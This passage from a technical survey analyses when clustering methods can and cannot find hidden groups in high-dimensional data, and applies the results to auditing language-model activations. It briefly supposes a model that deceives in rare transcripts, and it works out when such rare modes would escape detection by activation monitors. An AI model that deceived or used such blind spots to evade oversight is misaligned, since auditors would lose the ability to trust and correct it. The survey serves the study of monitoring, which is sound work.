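Setting q = 2 gives the spectral threshold again. When the centres lie at opposite ends of perpendicular axes, intermediate points with two links carry no information, and opposite centres cancel the contributions of those with an odd number of links, so the smallest useful number of links is four. Within the space the centres span, d is about K, and for q = 4 the factor exceeds 1 when Δ² is above K/n^(1/4). At a small separation, a fast method would therefore need about K⁴ points, or around six million for 50 groups.

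Carpentier and Verzelen also built an algorithm that reaches this bound by counting patterns with at least four links per intermediate point. It succeeds for the arrangement of centres used in their proof, and only when there are as many axes as dimensions. They conjecture that when d ≥ K, a fast algorithm exists for any centres once Δ² exceeds the larger of the known barriers, but nobody has found such an algorithm.

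### More groups than dimensions

When K is much larger than d, the centres can balance out in higher moments as well. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) takes its centres from error-correcting codes, which are sets of sign patterns, or codewords, that remain distinguishable after some signs are flipped. In certain codes, any few positions of a randomly chosen codeword look like independent coin flips. For example, 16 of the 128 sign patterns in seven dimensions form a code in which any three coordinates take all eight combinations equally often. Averages of products of up to three coordinates are therefore the same for these 16 patterns as for independent coin flips. Averages of some products of four coordinates differ, because those products have the same value for every codeword.

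The general construction uses the duals of BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes. It has 2(d + 1)^m centres, where m is a whole number, and its moments up to order 2m + 1 exactly match those of coin flips. Carpentier and Verzelen proved that, at a small separation, low-degree polynomials need at least about K²d^(3/2) points. The earlier lower bound was only dK². Their data are binary, but a known transformation turns them into a Gaussian mixture whose centres are closer together by a factor of about √log n. A fast algorithm for the Gaussian version would therefore also solve the binary one at a slightly larger separation.

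Behaviour modes may not be arranged like codewords. The theory in Carpentier and Verzelen's November paper doesn't need that arrangement, because it uses Gaussian centres, as Lesieur and colleagues did. Random centres don't cancel any moment exactly, but when K is well above d they point almost evenly in all directions, so the second moments are again close to a multiple of the identity. Comparing points 1 and 2 through an intermediate point then adds little to comparing them directly.

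In terms of patterns, the centres themselves now act as a source of noise, since among so many random centres some resemble each other by chance. Carpentier and Verzelen found that these chance resemblances drown the signal unless the number of links per intermediate point, q, satisfies

d^(q/2) ≥ K.

If K = d^(p/2), this means q ≥ p. The smallest whole number that qualifies is p rounded up, or ⌈p⌉. Putting q = ⌈p⌉ into the earlier factor gives the number of points that low-degree polynomials need at a separation growing more slowly than any power of K:

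n ≈ K²d^(⌈p⌉/2) = K³d^((⌈p⌉−p)/2).

They proved that this many points are necessary and, when p is not a whole number, also sufficient. Both results hold up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of K.

For example, with d = 100 and K = 316, p is 2.5 and patterns need three links per intermediate point. The formula then gives about 100 million points. Without a limit on computing time, about 5,500 points (dK/log K) would lower the information threshold to order log K. These figures omit constants and slowly growing factors and may be far off, but they differ by a factor of about 18,000, so a gap would remain even with some error.

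A polynomial that succeeds also does not necessarily give a fast algorithm. The polynomial in the proof has so many terms that evaluating them one by one takes longer than any fixed power of n. Carpentier and Verzelen leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can work with this number of points, so the computational threshold may be higher than the low-degree one.

Gaussian centres may be even harder to cluster than codewords when K is around d² or more, although the codewords hide more moments exactly. The signal in the codewords' first informative moment tensor is concentrated in a few large entries, which are easy to spot, while Gaussian centres spread about the same total signal over all the entries. This comparison depends on a conjecture that a fast algorithm can exploit the large entries. If the conjecture is right, clustering many groups is hard even when the centres are ordinary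 random points with no special arrangement.

### The low-degree conjecture and its disproof

All these bounds are theorems about polynomials, and it takes a further step to conclude that every fast algorithm fails. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins proposed a general principle, the low-degree conjecture, that would have supplied this step for many problems. It concerns detection, the task of deciding whether a data set is pure noise or contains a hidden structure. The low-degree advantage is the largest difference between a polynomial's average in one case and its average in the other, over all polynomials of a given degree, measured in standard deviations under pure noise. In its standard form, the conjecture held that if this advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log n, no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the two cases apart.

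Hopkins attached three conditions: pure noise must consist of independent entries, relabelling the items in the data must not change the probabilities, and the structured data must have a little random noise added before the test. The last condition was meant to exclude algebraic tricks. For example, low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish a large random system of linear equations in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, from one that has a solution. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, does so easily, but it fails if even a small fraction of the equations contain errors.

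Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted a broader version of the conjecture, which linked higher degrees to longer running times. They used a code that an algorithm can decode despite both noise and relabelling. Polynomials of degree up to a power of n have no advantage at all, so the broader conjecture implied a running time close to exponential in that power. Their algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps, which is far fewer but still more than polynomial.

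They also constructed random matrices for which the largest eigenvalue separates the two cases but polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) do not. This contradicts the common belief that low-degree polynomials can match simple spectral methods such as PCA. However, the example has dependent noise, so it does not meet Hopkins's conditions. It also does not change the conclusion for the isotropic Gaussian mixture, because random matrix theory shows directly that PCA fails there below K/√α.

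In July 2026 the standard version fell too. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, constructed random networks that look like pure noise to low-degree polynomials but that a fast test can recognise. The construction goes as follows, with all arithmetic modulo 2:

1. Give each node a hidden string of bits, whose length is a multiple of log n.
2. Use fixed formulas of low degree to expand each string into a longer list of bits, the node's vector.
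3. Choose a random rule that is linear in each of two vectors and returns 0 or 1, and link two nodes if the rule returns 1 for their vectors.
4. Relabel the nodes at random.

Mao chose the strings so that no small set of vectors adds up to zero. Any small set of links then behaves exactly like independent coin flips. A polynomial of degree D multiplies at most D links at a time, so its average is the same as for a random network. This holds for D up to order (log n)² or higher.

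The test that succeeds looks for a relation among many links at once. It picks a multiple of log n nodes as anchors, along with about √n other nodes. For each other node, it writes down the links to the anchors as a column of 0s and 1s and extends the column with products of these entries. It then uses Gaussian elimination to check whether some columns add up to zero. In a random network, they almost certainly don't. In Mao's networks, every entry of a column is a fairly simple formula in the node's short hidden string. There are fewer independent formulas of this kind than columns, so some columns must add up to zero.

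Unlike ordinary Gaussian elimination, this test still works with a small amount of noise. If a small enough fraction of the links are replaced by coin flips, many columns remain unchanged, and these are enough to produce the relation. The test takes time proportional to the size of the network. Mao also gives a version with Gaussian noise, so the failure of the conjecture does not depend on the data being binary.

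None of this yields a clustering algorithm. Mao's test detects a structure but does not sort anything into groups. It relies on relations modulo 2 that were built into the construction, and the random centres of a Gaussian mixture have no such relations. The noise is also far stronger in clustering. The test needs columns in which every entry is intact, whereas in a mixture with Δ² = 28 and d = 2,560 the centres account for only about 1% of the variance of each coordinate.

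The codeword centres are a more likely target because they have algebraic structure. A method that exploited this structure might cluster the data with fewer points than the low-degree bound requires, but it would have to tolerate a lot of noise. With Δ² = 28 and 1,023 dimensions, each observed sign matches its centre's only about 58% of the time.

The disproofs don't affect the clustering bounds, because the proofs of those bounds don't use the conjecture. Carpentier and Verzelen mention another approach, by Li, that does use it and works by turning a clustering algorithm into a detection test. The disproofs do remove a general reason to believe that when low-degree polynomials fail, all fast algorithms fail. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is added, but nobody has yet found natural conditions that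 do this. Until someone does, the evidence for a computational barrier has to be assessed separately for each problem. Carpentier and Verzelen, writing after the disproof, still regard the failure of low-degree polynomials as one of the most convincing signs of such a barrier, because these polynomials match the best known algorithms on many problems.

For clustering, the evidence that no fast algorithm does better is strongest when n ≤ dK and K is below √n. In that range, the physics calculation, random matrix theory and the low-degree proofs all give the threshold K/√α, and known algorithms succeed just above it. When there are more groups than dimensions, only the low-degree proofs support the lower bound, and no known polynomial-time algorithm reaches it.

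## How the gap changes with unequal groups, shaped noise and sparse differences

The thresholds so far assume groups of equal size, noise of equal strength in every direction, and centres that differ in every coordinate. Behaviour modes may break all three assumptions. A model might deceive in one transcript out of a thousand, its activations might vary far more in some directions than in others, and the deception might change only a few entries of each vector. Breaking any one of these assumptions can create a hard region even with two groups, although the standard two-group model has none.

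### Rare groups

Suppose that a fraction ε of the points belongs to a rare group, and that its centre differs from the centre of the other points by a vector δ. Whether a point is rare is a yes-or-no variable with variance ε(1−ε). The groups therefore add ε(1−ε)‖δ‖² to the variance along δ and nothing to the variance in perpendicular directions. PCA detects extra variance in one direction only if it exceeds the noise variance σ² times 1/√α, so the spectral condition is

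ε(1−ε)‖δ‖²/σ² > √(d/n).

The spectral threshold for two equal groups, in terms of the separation Δ² = ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), is Δ² > 2/√α, which agrees with the general formula K/√α. When the smaller group has a small fraction ε of the points, the threshold is roughly Δ² > 1/(2ε√α), so a group with 1% of the points has almost the same threshold as a mixture of 50 equal groups.

At a fixed separation, halving ε means PCA needs four times as many points, and so twice as many examples of the rare group. Larger groups, such as topics, don't change the condition if their centres differ in other directions. But they take up the leading principal components, so an auditor who keeps only the first few may discard the one that reveals the rare group.

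K-means can also miss a rare group even with unlimited data. With K = 2, it can either separate the rare group or cut the main cloud in half. Separating the rare group lowers the average squared distance between points and their centres by ε(1−ε)‖δ‖². Cutting a Gaussian cloud in half lowers it by 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ². If ε(1−ε)‖δ‖²/σ² is below about 0.64, the second reduction is larger, so k-means cuts the main cloud. PCA does not have this limit, because its threshold falls as n grows.

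Guarantees for other fast methods show a similar weakness. *Cutoff for Exact Recovery of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Chen and Yang, 2020) analyses a convex version of k-means that does not require the group sizes as input. With a moderate number of equal groups, it sorts every point correctly at almost the smallest separation at which any method can. But if one group is rare, the paper's theorem requires ‖δ‖²/σ² to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, however many points there are. *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* (2026) calls such requirements very restrictive when ε is around 1/√n, and proposes a method that needs less separation when one group dominates and n is much larger than d.

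The same work warns that a method can have a small average error while missing a minority group entirely. If the minority's share ε is 1%, assigning every point to the common group is 99% accurate. Caltagirone, Lelarge and Miolane (2016), in *Recovering asymmetric communities in the stochastic block model*, avoid this problem by scoring a method as the fraction of correct labels in one group plus the fraction in the other, minus 1. Any rule that ignores the data then scores 0.

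They used this score to study networks with two groups of nodes. Both groups have the same average number of links per node, so a node's number of links doesn't help identify its group. The results are relevant to clustering because finding groups in a dense network also amounts to finding a low-rank matrix in noise, as Miolane (2018) explains in *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation*.

In these networks, spectral methods need a signal strength above 1, whatever the group sizes. If the smaller group has more than 1/2 − 1/(2√3), or about 21%, of the nodes, no method works at a weaker signal. Below 21%, an informative solution can exist at a signal weaker than 1. For a group with 5% of the nodes, Caltagirone and colleagues found that this solution appears at a signal of about 0.58, and they proved that recovery is impossible below that point. The information threshold lies between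 0.58 and 1, and can be calculated using a theorem from *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2016).

*Rank-one matrix estimation* (2018) reports the same critical share and finds that AMP starts to work at the same signal strength as spectral methods, however unequal the groups are. *Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems* (2018) also finds that the transition changes from gradual to abrupt once the groups are unequal enough. It remains a conjecture that no other fast algorithm succeeds in the gap.

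For a Gaussian mixture, the critical share depends on α as well. It follows from the state evolution that Miolane gives for a single hidden direction, if the direction of δ is random. Write r for ε(1−ε)‖δ‖²/σ², and let b again be the accuracy of the labels. Expanding for small b gives

new b ≈ αr² b + α²r⁴ (1/(2ε(1−ε)) − 3 − 1/r) b².

At the spectral threshold, r = 1/√α. The expression in brackets is then positive, which guarantees a hard region, when

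ε(1−ε) < 1/(6 + 2√α).

When α is close to 0, this again means a share below 21%. The limit falls to 15% for α = 1 and 4% for α = 100, so more data restrict the problem to rarer groups. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since a hard region can exist even when this expansion does not reveal it.

The term 1/(2ε(1−ε)) comes from the imbalance in the labels. Points in a rare group lie far from the overall average, while the others lie close to it. Once an algorithm has a rough estimate of the direction of δ, it can pick out the rare points along that direction and give them more weight, which improves the estimate. Without a rough estimate to start from, it can't distinguish the rare points through the noise, so it can't make this improvement.

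The argument that Banks and colleagues used for equal groups gives an idea of how wide the hard region is. There are about e^(nh) ways to choose εn points out of n, where h = −ε log ε − (1−ε) log(1−ε). Comparing the score of the true grouping with the highest score that noise could produce among so many candidates shows that exhaustive search beats chance when

ε(1−ε)‖δ‖²/σ² > 2√(h/α) + 2h.

With α = 1 and ε = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.59, whereas PCA needs 1. Separations from about 30 to 50 are therefore hard. For a group ten times rarer, the right-hand side is 0.19, so PCA needs about five times as much separation as exhaustive search.

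### Noise of unknown shape

An auditor who knows how strong the noise is in each direction can rescale the data to make the noise isotropic, and the earlier theory then applies. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate the noise from data in which the groups are already mixed together. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, rescales the data so that their total variance is 1 in every direction, but this also removes the extra variance that PCA uses to find the groups.

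The two equal clouds from the beginning have centres 4 apart and noise of variance 1, so the total variance along the line through the centres is 5. Whitening shrinks the data along that line by a factor of √5, which puts the centres at ±0.89 and gives each group a standard deviation of 0.45 around its centre. The groups coincide in every other direction, so they form two parallel layers, and the whole cloud has the same covariance matrix as a single round Gaussian. PCA therefore cannot detect the groups after whitening, however many points there are, whereas before whitening it began to detect them at about 160 points.

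Higher moments still reveal the layers. If the layers are infinitely thin and lie at ±1, the fourth power of the coordinate across them averages 1, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. But finding a direction with an unusual fourth moment takes far more data. *Clustering a Mixture of Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (2021) reports that about d points contain enough information to separate two such groups if the noise across the layers is weak enough, but its best algorithm needs about d², ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 2,560, these numbers are about 2,600 and 6.6 million. The paper conjectures that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat random guessing with fewer than about d² points. Its evidence is that low-degree polynomials fail to detect the groups below about d² points, and that the sum-of-squares method fails below about d^(3/2).

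Additional layers can make the direction harder to find. For example, if two-thirds of the points lie in a layer at 0 and one-sixth lie in each of two layers at ±√3, the variance is 1, the fourth moment is 3 and the odd moments are all zero, as for a Gaussian. The sixth moment is the first to differ, at 9 instead of 15. The match still holds if the layers have some thickness and are moved closer together to keep the variance at 1. In general, K well-placed layers can match the first 2K − 1 moments.

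Diakonikolas, Kane and co-authors introduced such layers in 2017 to prove lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms. In this model, as *Curse of Heterogeneity* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes it, an algorithm chooses a bounded function, receives the function's average with an error about as large as n random points would produce, and then chooses another function. It has no access to individual points. The number of rounds measures how much computation the algorithm uses. The model covers most common methods, including matrix decomposition, convex optimisation and the standard routine for fitting Gaussian mixtures.

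Parallel layers are hard for these algorithms because a query informative about one direction is almost useless for others. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and the low-order moments don't narrow the search. The algorithm must either try an enormous number of directions or obtain averages as precise as those from a very large data set.

Carpentier and Verzelen report a result for mixtures in which the noise has an unknown covariance matrix and variance at most 1 in every direction. If the closest centres are K^γ apart, a statistical-query algorithm needs on the order of d^(c/γ) steps, where c is a constant. The exponent grows without limit as γ approaches zero. With isotropic noise, by contrast, Liu and Li's algorithm can cluster at a small separation in polynomial time if it has enough data. When the shape of the noise is unknown and K grows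 like a power of d, more data doesn't remove the barrier for statistical-query algorithms.

Cryptography provides evidence about all fast algorithms, not just one family. Learning with errors is the problem of finding a secret list of whole numbers from many linear equations in modular arithmetic that hold only approximately. Many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers depend on its difficulty. In the continuous version, the analyst sees random Gaussian vectors and, for each one, the fractional part of its scaled inner product with a hidden direction, plus a little noise. A variant keeps only the vectors whose fractional part is close to zero, so the points lie in thin, equally spaced layers.

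*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof by Bruna and co-authors that this variant is hard if certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems include finding short vectors in it. A fast algorithm for finding the layers could be used to build a fast quantum algorithm for even the worst instances of these problems. The hardness of the lattice problems is unproved, but cryptographers already rely on it. No comparable result supports the belief that the isotropic mixture has a hard region.

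### What a lattice algorithm can do without noise

Zadik and colleagues showed that the layers are easy to find if they have no thickness at all. Their algorithm needs only d + 1 points. For layers at ±1 it rests on the following idea:

1. Any d + 1 points z₁, z₂, … in d dimensions satisfy a relation c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … = 0, and the analyst can calculate the coefficients c.
2. The inner product of each point with the hidden direction is exactly its label, which is 1 or −1. Taking the inner product of the whole relation with that direction gives c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0, where the x are the labels.
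3. The labels are therefore a solution in small whole numbers to an equation with known coefficients, and almost certainly the only one apart from its multiples. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which finds short vectors in lattices, can find this solution in polynomial time.
4. Once the labels are known, ordinary linear equations give the hidden direction.

This contradicted a widespread belief that about d² points were necessary. The belief rested on correct lower bounds for low-degree polynomials and the sum-of-squares method, but those bounds don't apply to lattice methods. Zadik and colleagues also proved that d − 1 points are too few to determine the direction exactly, so their algorithm uses nearly as few points as possible.

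The method fails with noise because the equation in step 2 no longer holds exactly. Suppose the coefficients are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and the layers have thickness τ. The true labels then give a sum of about τ instead of 0. For d = 2,560 there are about 10⁷⁷¹ possible lists of labels, and their sums are spread over a range of order 1. Even if τ were 10⁻⁷⁰⁰, around 10⁷¹ wrong lists would fit as well as the right one.

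More points help with this part of the problem because 2d points satisfy d independent relations. If the layers are thin enough, hardly any wrong list comes close to satisfying them all. But the lattice algorithm is only guaranteed to find a vector within an exponentially large factor of the shortest one, so it works only when the equations hold with extreme precision. Diakonikolas and Kane independently found a similar algorithm that uses 2d points and tolerates noise, but only if the noise is exponentially small in d. Even storing activations as 32-bit numbers introduces relative rounding errors of around 10⁻⁷, so an auditor could not use either algorithm.

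The lattice result shows that certain kinds of algorithm can fail on a clustering problem that isn't hard. This matters less for auditing than for theory, because real activations are noisy and the only known exceptions for this problem fail under noise. The cryptographic argument for hardness covers every fast algorithm when the data has noise and many equally spaced layers, but for two noisy layers the only evidence so far that fast algorithms need d² points is that particular methods fail with fewer.

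Layers also need carefully chosen positions and sizes to match many moments of a Gaussian, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce them. After whitening, rare groups are easier to find than equal ones because they make the data lopsided, which affects the third moment. *Recovering Imbalanced Clusters via Gradient-Based Projection Pursuit* (2025) studies a hidden direction along which a share p of the points forms the smaller group. Its low-degree analysis suggests that a fast method needs about p·d^(3/2) points, again up to logarithmic factors. For d = 2,560 and p = 5%, that is about 6,500 points, compared with 6.6 million for equal layers. This is a lower bound, so a practical method may need more.

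If the noise is already close to isotropic, whitening can do harm, because it turns a problem that PCA could solve with a moderate number of points into one that requires higher moments.

### Groups that differ in a few coordinates

Suppose the noise is isotropic again, but the centres differ in only s of the d coordinates. An analyst can look for those coordinates by calculating each coordinate's variance separately. With two equal groups and a difference spread evenly over the s coordinates, each of the s has extra variance ‖δ‖²/(4s). The sample variance of a noise coordinate fluctuates by about σ²√(2/n), so the relevant coordinates can be detected when ‖δ‖²/σ² is larger than s/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. PCA doesn't use the sparsity and needs a ratio of about √(d/n), so checking coordinates one at a time is better only if s is below about √d.

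Fan and colleagues divided the possible signals for two groups into three ranges, ignoring some logarithmic factors:

- If ‖δ‖²/σ² is below √(s log d/n), no method can detect that there are two groups.
- Between that value and s/√n, a slow algorithm can detect them, but statistical-query algorithms with a polynomial number of queries cannot.
- Above s/√n, a fast algorithm succeeds.

More data can again move a problem out of the hard region. At a fixed signal strength, a fast algorithm works once n exceeds about s²σ⁴/‖δ‖⁴.

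Other proof methods give the same barrier. *Computationally efficient sparse clustering* (2020) finds low-degree evidence for a gap when s² is larger than n. *Average-Case Lower Bounds for Learning Sparse Mixtures, Robust Estimation and Semirandom Adversaries* (2019) shows that a fast algorithm using far fewer than s² points would solve a version of the planted clique problem that researchers believe is hard.

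In 2025, *Computational lower bounds in latent models* extended the low-degree analysis to sparse differences among K groups. A simple two-step method shows roughly what separation is enough. It first finds the s coordinates where the groups differ, which requires Δ² to be above about s/√n. It then clusters the points using only those coordinates, which requires Δ² to be above the earlier computational threshold with s in place of d. Exhaustive search can do both steps at once. When s log d is small compared with n, its threshold is about √(sK log K/n) + log K, which is the earlier information threshold with s in place of d.

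*Subspace clustering in high-dimensions* (Pesce, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) gives exact thresholds when s is a fixed fraction ρ of d. Its phase diagram for two equal groups with α = 2 shows where clustering is impossible, hard or easy as ρ and the separation change. The easy region, where AMP works, begins at Δ² = K/√α (1.41 in this case) for every ρ, even when the centres differ in very few coordinates. The expansion of state evolution near b = 0 doesn't depend on ρ, because knowing that the centres are sparse helps only once the algorithm has a rough estimate of them.

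The information threshold does depend on ρ. It falls well below 1.41 when ρ is small, which creates a hard region for two groups even though K is below 4 + 2√α. For many groups and small ρ, it is approximately

Δ² = √(Kρ log(1/ρ)/α).

With ten groups and ρ = 1%, this is about 15 times lower than K/√α. That factor overstates what an auditor would gain, because just above the information threshold even the best estimator recovers a good deal about the centres but very little about which point belongs to which group. With α = 2, the formulas of Pesce and colleagues give a rescaled label accuracy of at most about 0.05.

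In simulations with 8,000 points in 4,000 dimensions, AMP began to work where the theory predicted. Sparse PCA, a version of PCA that looks for directions with few nonzero entries, was only slightly better than ordinary PCA when 18% of the coordinates differed, but clearly better when 5% did. Below K/√α, sparse methods did better than chance only when s was around √n or smaller. This agrees with the other results, in which s is much smaller than d.

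### Choosing the right basis

Whether a difference is sparse depends on the coordinates. A behaviour might change thousands of neurons slightly but only a few coordinates in another basis. If the noise is isotropic, rotating the data into that basis reduces s without changing the noise distribution or the distance between the centres.

How much this helps depends strongly on s. With n = d = 2,560 and σ = 1, the sample variance of each noise coordinate fluctuates by about 0.028, and the largest of the 2,560 values will be about 0.11 above average. A coordinate's variance has to exceed that level to stand out. For two groups of any relative size, ε(1−ε)‖δ‖² must therefore be above 0.11s, whereas PCA requires it to be above 1. As a result, the new basis helps this simple test beat PCA only if the groups differ in nine coordinates or fewer. More data doesn't change that number, because both thresholds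 fall at the same rate.

However, if a single coordinate captures the whole difference, the separation needed to notice a group with 1% of the points falls from about 50 to 5.6. Knowing in advance which coordinates matter also helps when many of them do. An auditor who could discard all but the right 100 coordinates would lower the spectral threshold by a factor of √(2,560/100), or about 5.

These figures assume that the noise has the same variance in every coordinate. In real activations the variance may differ between coordinates, and then an 11% excess in one coordinate is weak evidence of the behaviour unless the auditor knows what that coordinate's variance would be without it.

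## Where auditors' data fall relative to the thresholds

Placing an auditor's data relative to the thresholds takes four numbers: n, d, K and the separation Δ². The auditor knows n and d, has to guess K, and can estimate Δ² only from behaviours that somebody has already labelled. Take d = 4,096, the width of the Llama model that *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured, and suppose for now that activations follow the isotropic Gaussian mixture. (They don't, and the misfits turn out to matter a great deal.)

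### Fifty equal groups

For 50 equal groups, the hard region that Lesieur and colleagues found closes at α = 529, where the critical number of groups, 4 + 2√α, reaches 50. In 4,096 dimensions that means 529 × 4,096 points, or about 2.2 million. An auditor with more independent points than that has no hard region to worry about. With fewer, the thresholds are these:

| Points n | α | Hard region exists for K above | Spectral threshold Δ² for K = 50 | Same, as distance between centres | No method works for K = 50 below Δ² of |
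|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 6 | 50 | 10σ | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 32 | 8σ | 13 |
| 100,000 | 24 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 4.5σ | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 244 | 35.3 | 3.2 | 2.5σ | 1.3 |

The 2.2 million figure, the critical K and the spectral thresholds are exact in the limit of large n and d. The last column is only a bound, from the proof by Banks and colleagues, so the information threshold lies between that bound and the spectral threshold.

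When K is above the critical number, a hard region exists, but whether the data lie in it depends on how far apart the group centres are. With a million points and 50 groups, PCA finds groups whose centres are 5σ apart, and no method finds groups whose centres are 1σ apart. The gap can matter only when the centres are between about 1.6σ and 2.5σ apart. Even in that range a better algorithm would gain little, because at 2.5σ someone who knew all 50 centres would still put only about a third of the points in the right group.

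### One point in a thousand

Rare modes are more worrying. Suppose a fraction ε = 0.1% of a million points belong to a mode whose centre lies at a distance ‖δ‖ from the centre of the rest. PCA detects the mode when ε(1−ε)‖δ‖²/σ² exceeds √(d/n). Here √(d/n) is 0.064 and ε(1−ε) is 0.000999, so ‖δ‖²/σ² must exceed 64, and the shift ‖δ‖ must exceed 8σ. With 100,000 points, √(d/n) rises to 0.202 and the required shift rises to about 14σ.

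Both figures are exact in the limit, but they apply only to PCA. In the smaller data set the mode has only 100 members, so comparing points pair by pair may work better than PCA. Pairwise comparison needs a Δ² of order √d = 64, or a shift of about 11σ, up to logarithmic factors.

Exhaustive search can succeed with a smaller shift. For a million points, the counting bound for rare groups, 2√(h/α) + 2h, is 0.027, which corresponds to a shift of 5.2σ. In principle, exhaustive search can therefore recover a mode shifted by 6σ or 7σ better than chance, while PCA and AMP both miss it. An auditor could easily be in this hard region if real behaviours produce shifts of that size.

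### More groups than dimensions

K might also be far larger than 50, because every recurring topic, format and turn of phrase adds to it. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for locating concepts inside a model, fits 9,000 Gaussian components to activations from a large text collection. If K were 32,768, it would be eight times the number of dimensions.

With K = 32,768 groups in d = 4,096 dimensions, K = d^(p/2) for p = 2.5. Carpentier and Verzelen's formula for the number of points that low-degree polynomials need at a small separation is K²d^(⌈p⌉/2), which gives 32,768² × 4,096^(3/2), or about 3 × 10¹⁴. Storing that many activations at two bytes per entry would take more than two million terabytes. Without a limit on computing time, about dK/log K points would be enough, which is 1.3 × 10⁷. For 9,000 groups, the two formulas give 2 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10⁶.

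These numbers hold only up to constants and slowly growing factors. The larger one is also an extrapolation, because the theorem behind it doesn't apply when d is this small. For p = 2.5, one of its conditions requires √d to be at least 2^4,800, and here √d is 64. Still, for 32,768 groups the two numbers differ by a factor of about 20 million, so even large errors would leave a gap between them.

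No auditor will collect 10¹⁴ points, so the thresholds at smaller n matter more. Up to about K² points, or a billion, the low-degree threshold stays at √d = 64, a distance of 11σ. The information threshold is of order √(dK log K/n) + log K, which is about 48 for a million points and 12 for a billion. The gap therefore widens as the data set grows over this range, whereas with 50 groups more data close it. At a million points, the unknown constants could account for the whole difference between the two thresholds.

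### How far apart known behaviours are

Several recent papers measured the distance between classes of activations with known labels. None of them reports Δ², but most of their figures convert to it if the noise is isotropic.

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compares posts about self-harm with control posts. It projects their activations onto the line through the two class averages and calculates Cohen's d, the distance between the averages in standard deviations along that line. In Llama 3.2-3B, d peaks at 2.20 in layer 14. Δ² is half the square of d, or 2.4. If the researchers measured d on the same posts that defined the line, the true values of both are somewhat lower.

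Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, scored factual and hallucinated answers by their distance from class centres. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. For two isotropic Gaussian groups and the best linear score, the AUROC equals Φ(Δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A few of their results convert as follows:

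| Model | Test set | AUROC | Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | FEVER (checking claims) | 0.515 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HaluEval (question answering) | 0.727 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.939 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | HaluEval (question answering) | 0.983 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 1.000 | above 10 |

A score that uses only one of the two centres is less accurate, so some of these values may be too low. The perfect result on MuSiQue appears in layer 1, which suggests that something about the wording already separates the two classes, so the result may not reflect hallucination at all.

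Suppose that each behaviour were one of 50 equal groups in a million points, where PCA needs a Δ² of 3.2 and no method works below 1.3. PCA would find the HaluEval hallucinations in Llama, where Δ² is 4.5, but no method would find them in Gemma, where it is 0.4. The self-harm posts have a Δ² of 2.4, which falls between the two limits, where the statistical-computational gap may lie.

A behaviour that an auditor is looking for will usually be rarer than one group in fifty. If self-harm made up 0.1% of the data, its shift of 2.2σ would be far below the 8σ that PCA needs, and PCA would need about 175 million points to find it. The counting bound gives no guarantee at 2.2σ for any number of points, so the known results don't establish whether such a mode is in the hard region or below the information threshold.

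Knowing the direction would help somewhat. A cut that flags the most extreme 0.1% of ordinary points would catch about 19% of the mode, with five false alarms for every true case. An auditor who reads the flagged points would still find plenty of true cases, but finding the direction requires labels.

A different measure gives a much larger separation. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) divides the distance between two class averages by the spread within the classes, summed over all coordinates. For text that does or doesn't express credibility, this ratio reaches 1.17 in GPT-2-XL, the highest of seven concepts. If the noise were isotropic, Δ² would be d/2 times the square of this ratio. GPT-2-XL has d = 1,600 dimensions, so Δ² would be about 1,100, and even single linkage would separate the classes.

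That number is unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the contrasting texts, so the classes may differ more consistently than they would in natural text. The conversion also uses the noise variance averaged over all coordinates, and Henry warns that a few rogue dimensions account for most of that variance. Δ² would be about 7 if nearly all the variance were split equally among ten directions and the centres differed along those ten, but it could be well above 1,100 if the centres differed along directions with less noise.

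Raw distances can also understate separation. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) compares embeddings of genuine and hallucinated responses, and the average distance between the classes is close to the average distance within them. With isotropic noise, Δ² = d(ratio² − 1), where the ratio is the between-class distance divided by the within-class distance, so in 4,096 dimensions a ratio of only 1.01 gives a Δ² of 82.

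Some classes may not be distinguishable in the activations at all. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) took 100 sentences with hate speech and 100 without, reduced their activations to 50 principal components, and found no reliable difference between the two groups' averages or covariance matrices. Adding a classification prompt didn't help, because it moved all the sentences towards the same region. With so few sentences, the test could have missed a weak signal. But if a test that uses the labels finds no difference, a clustering run that finds nothing is not evidence of a computational gap.

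### Uneven noise

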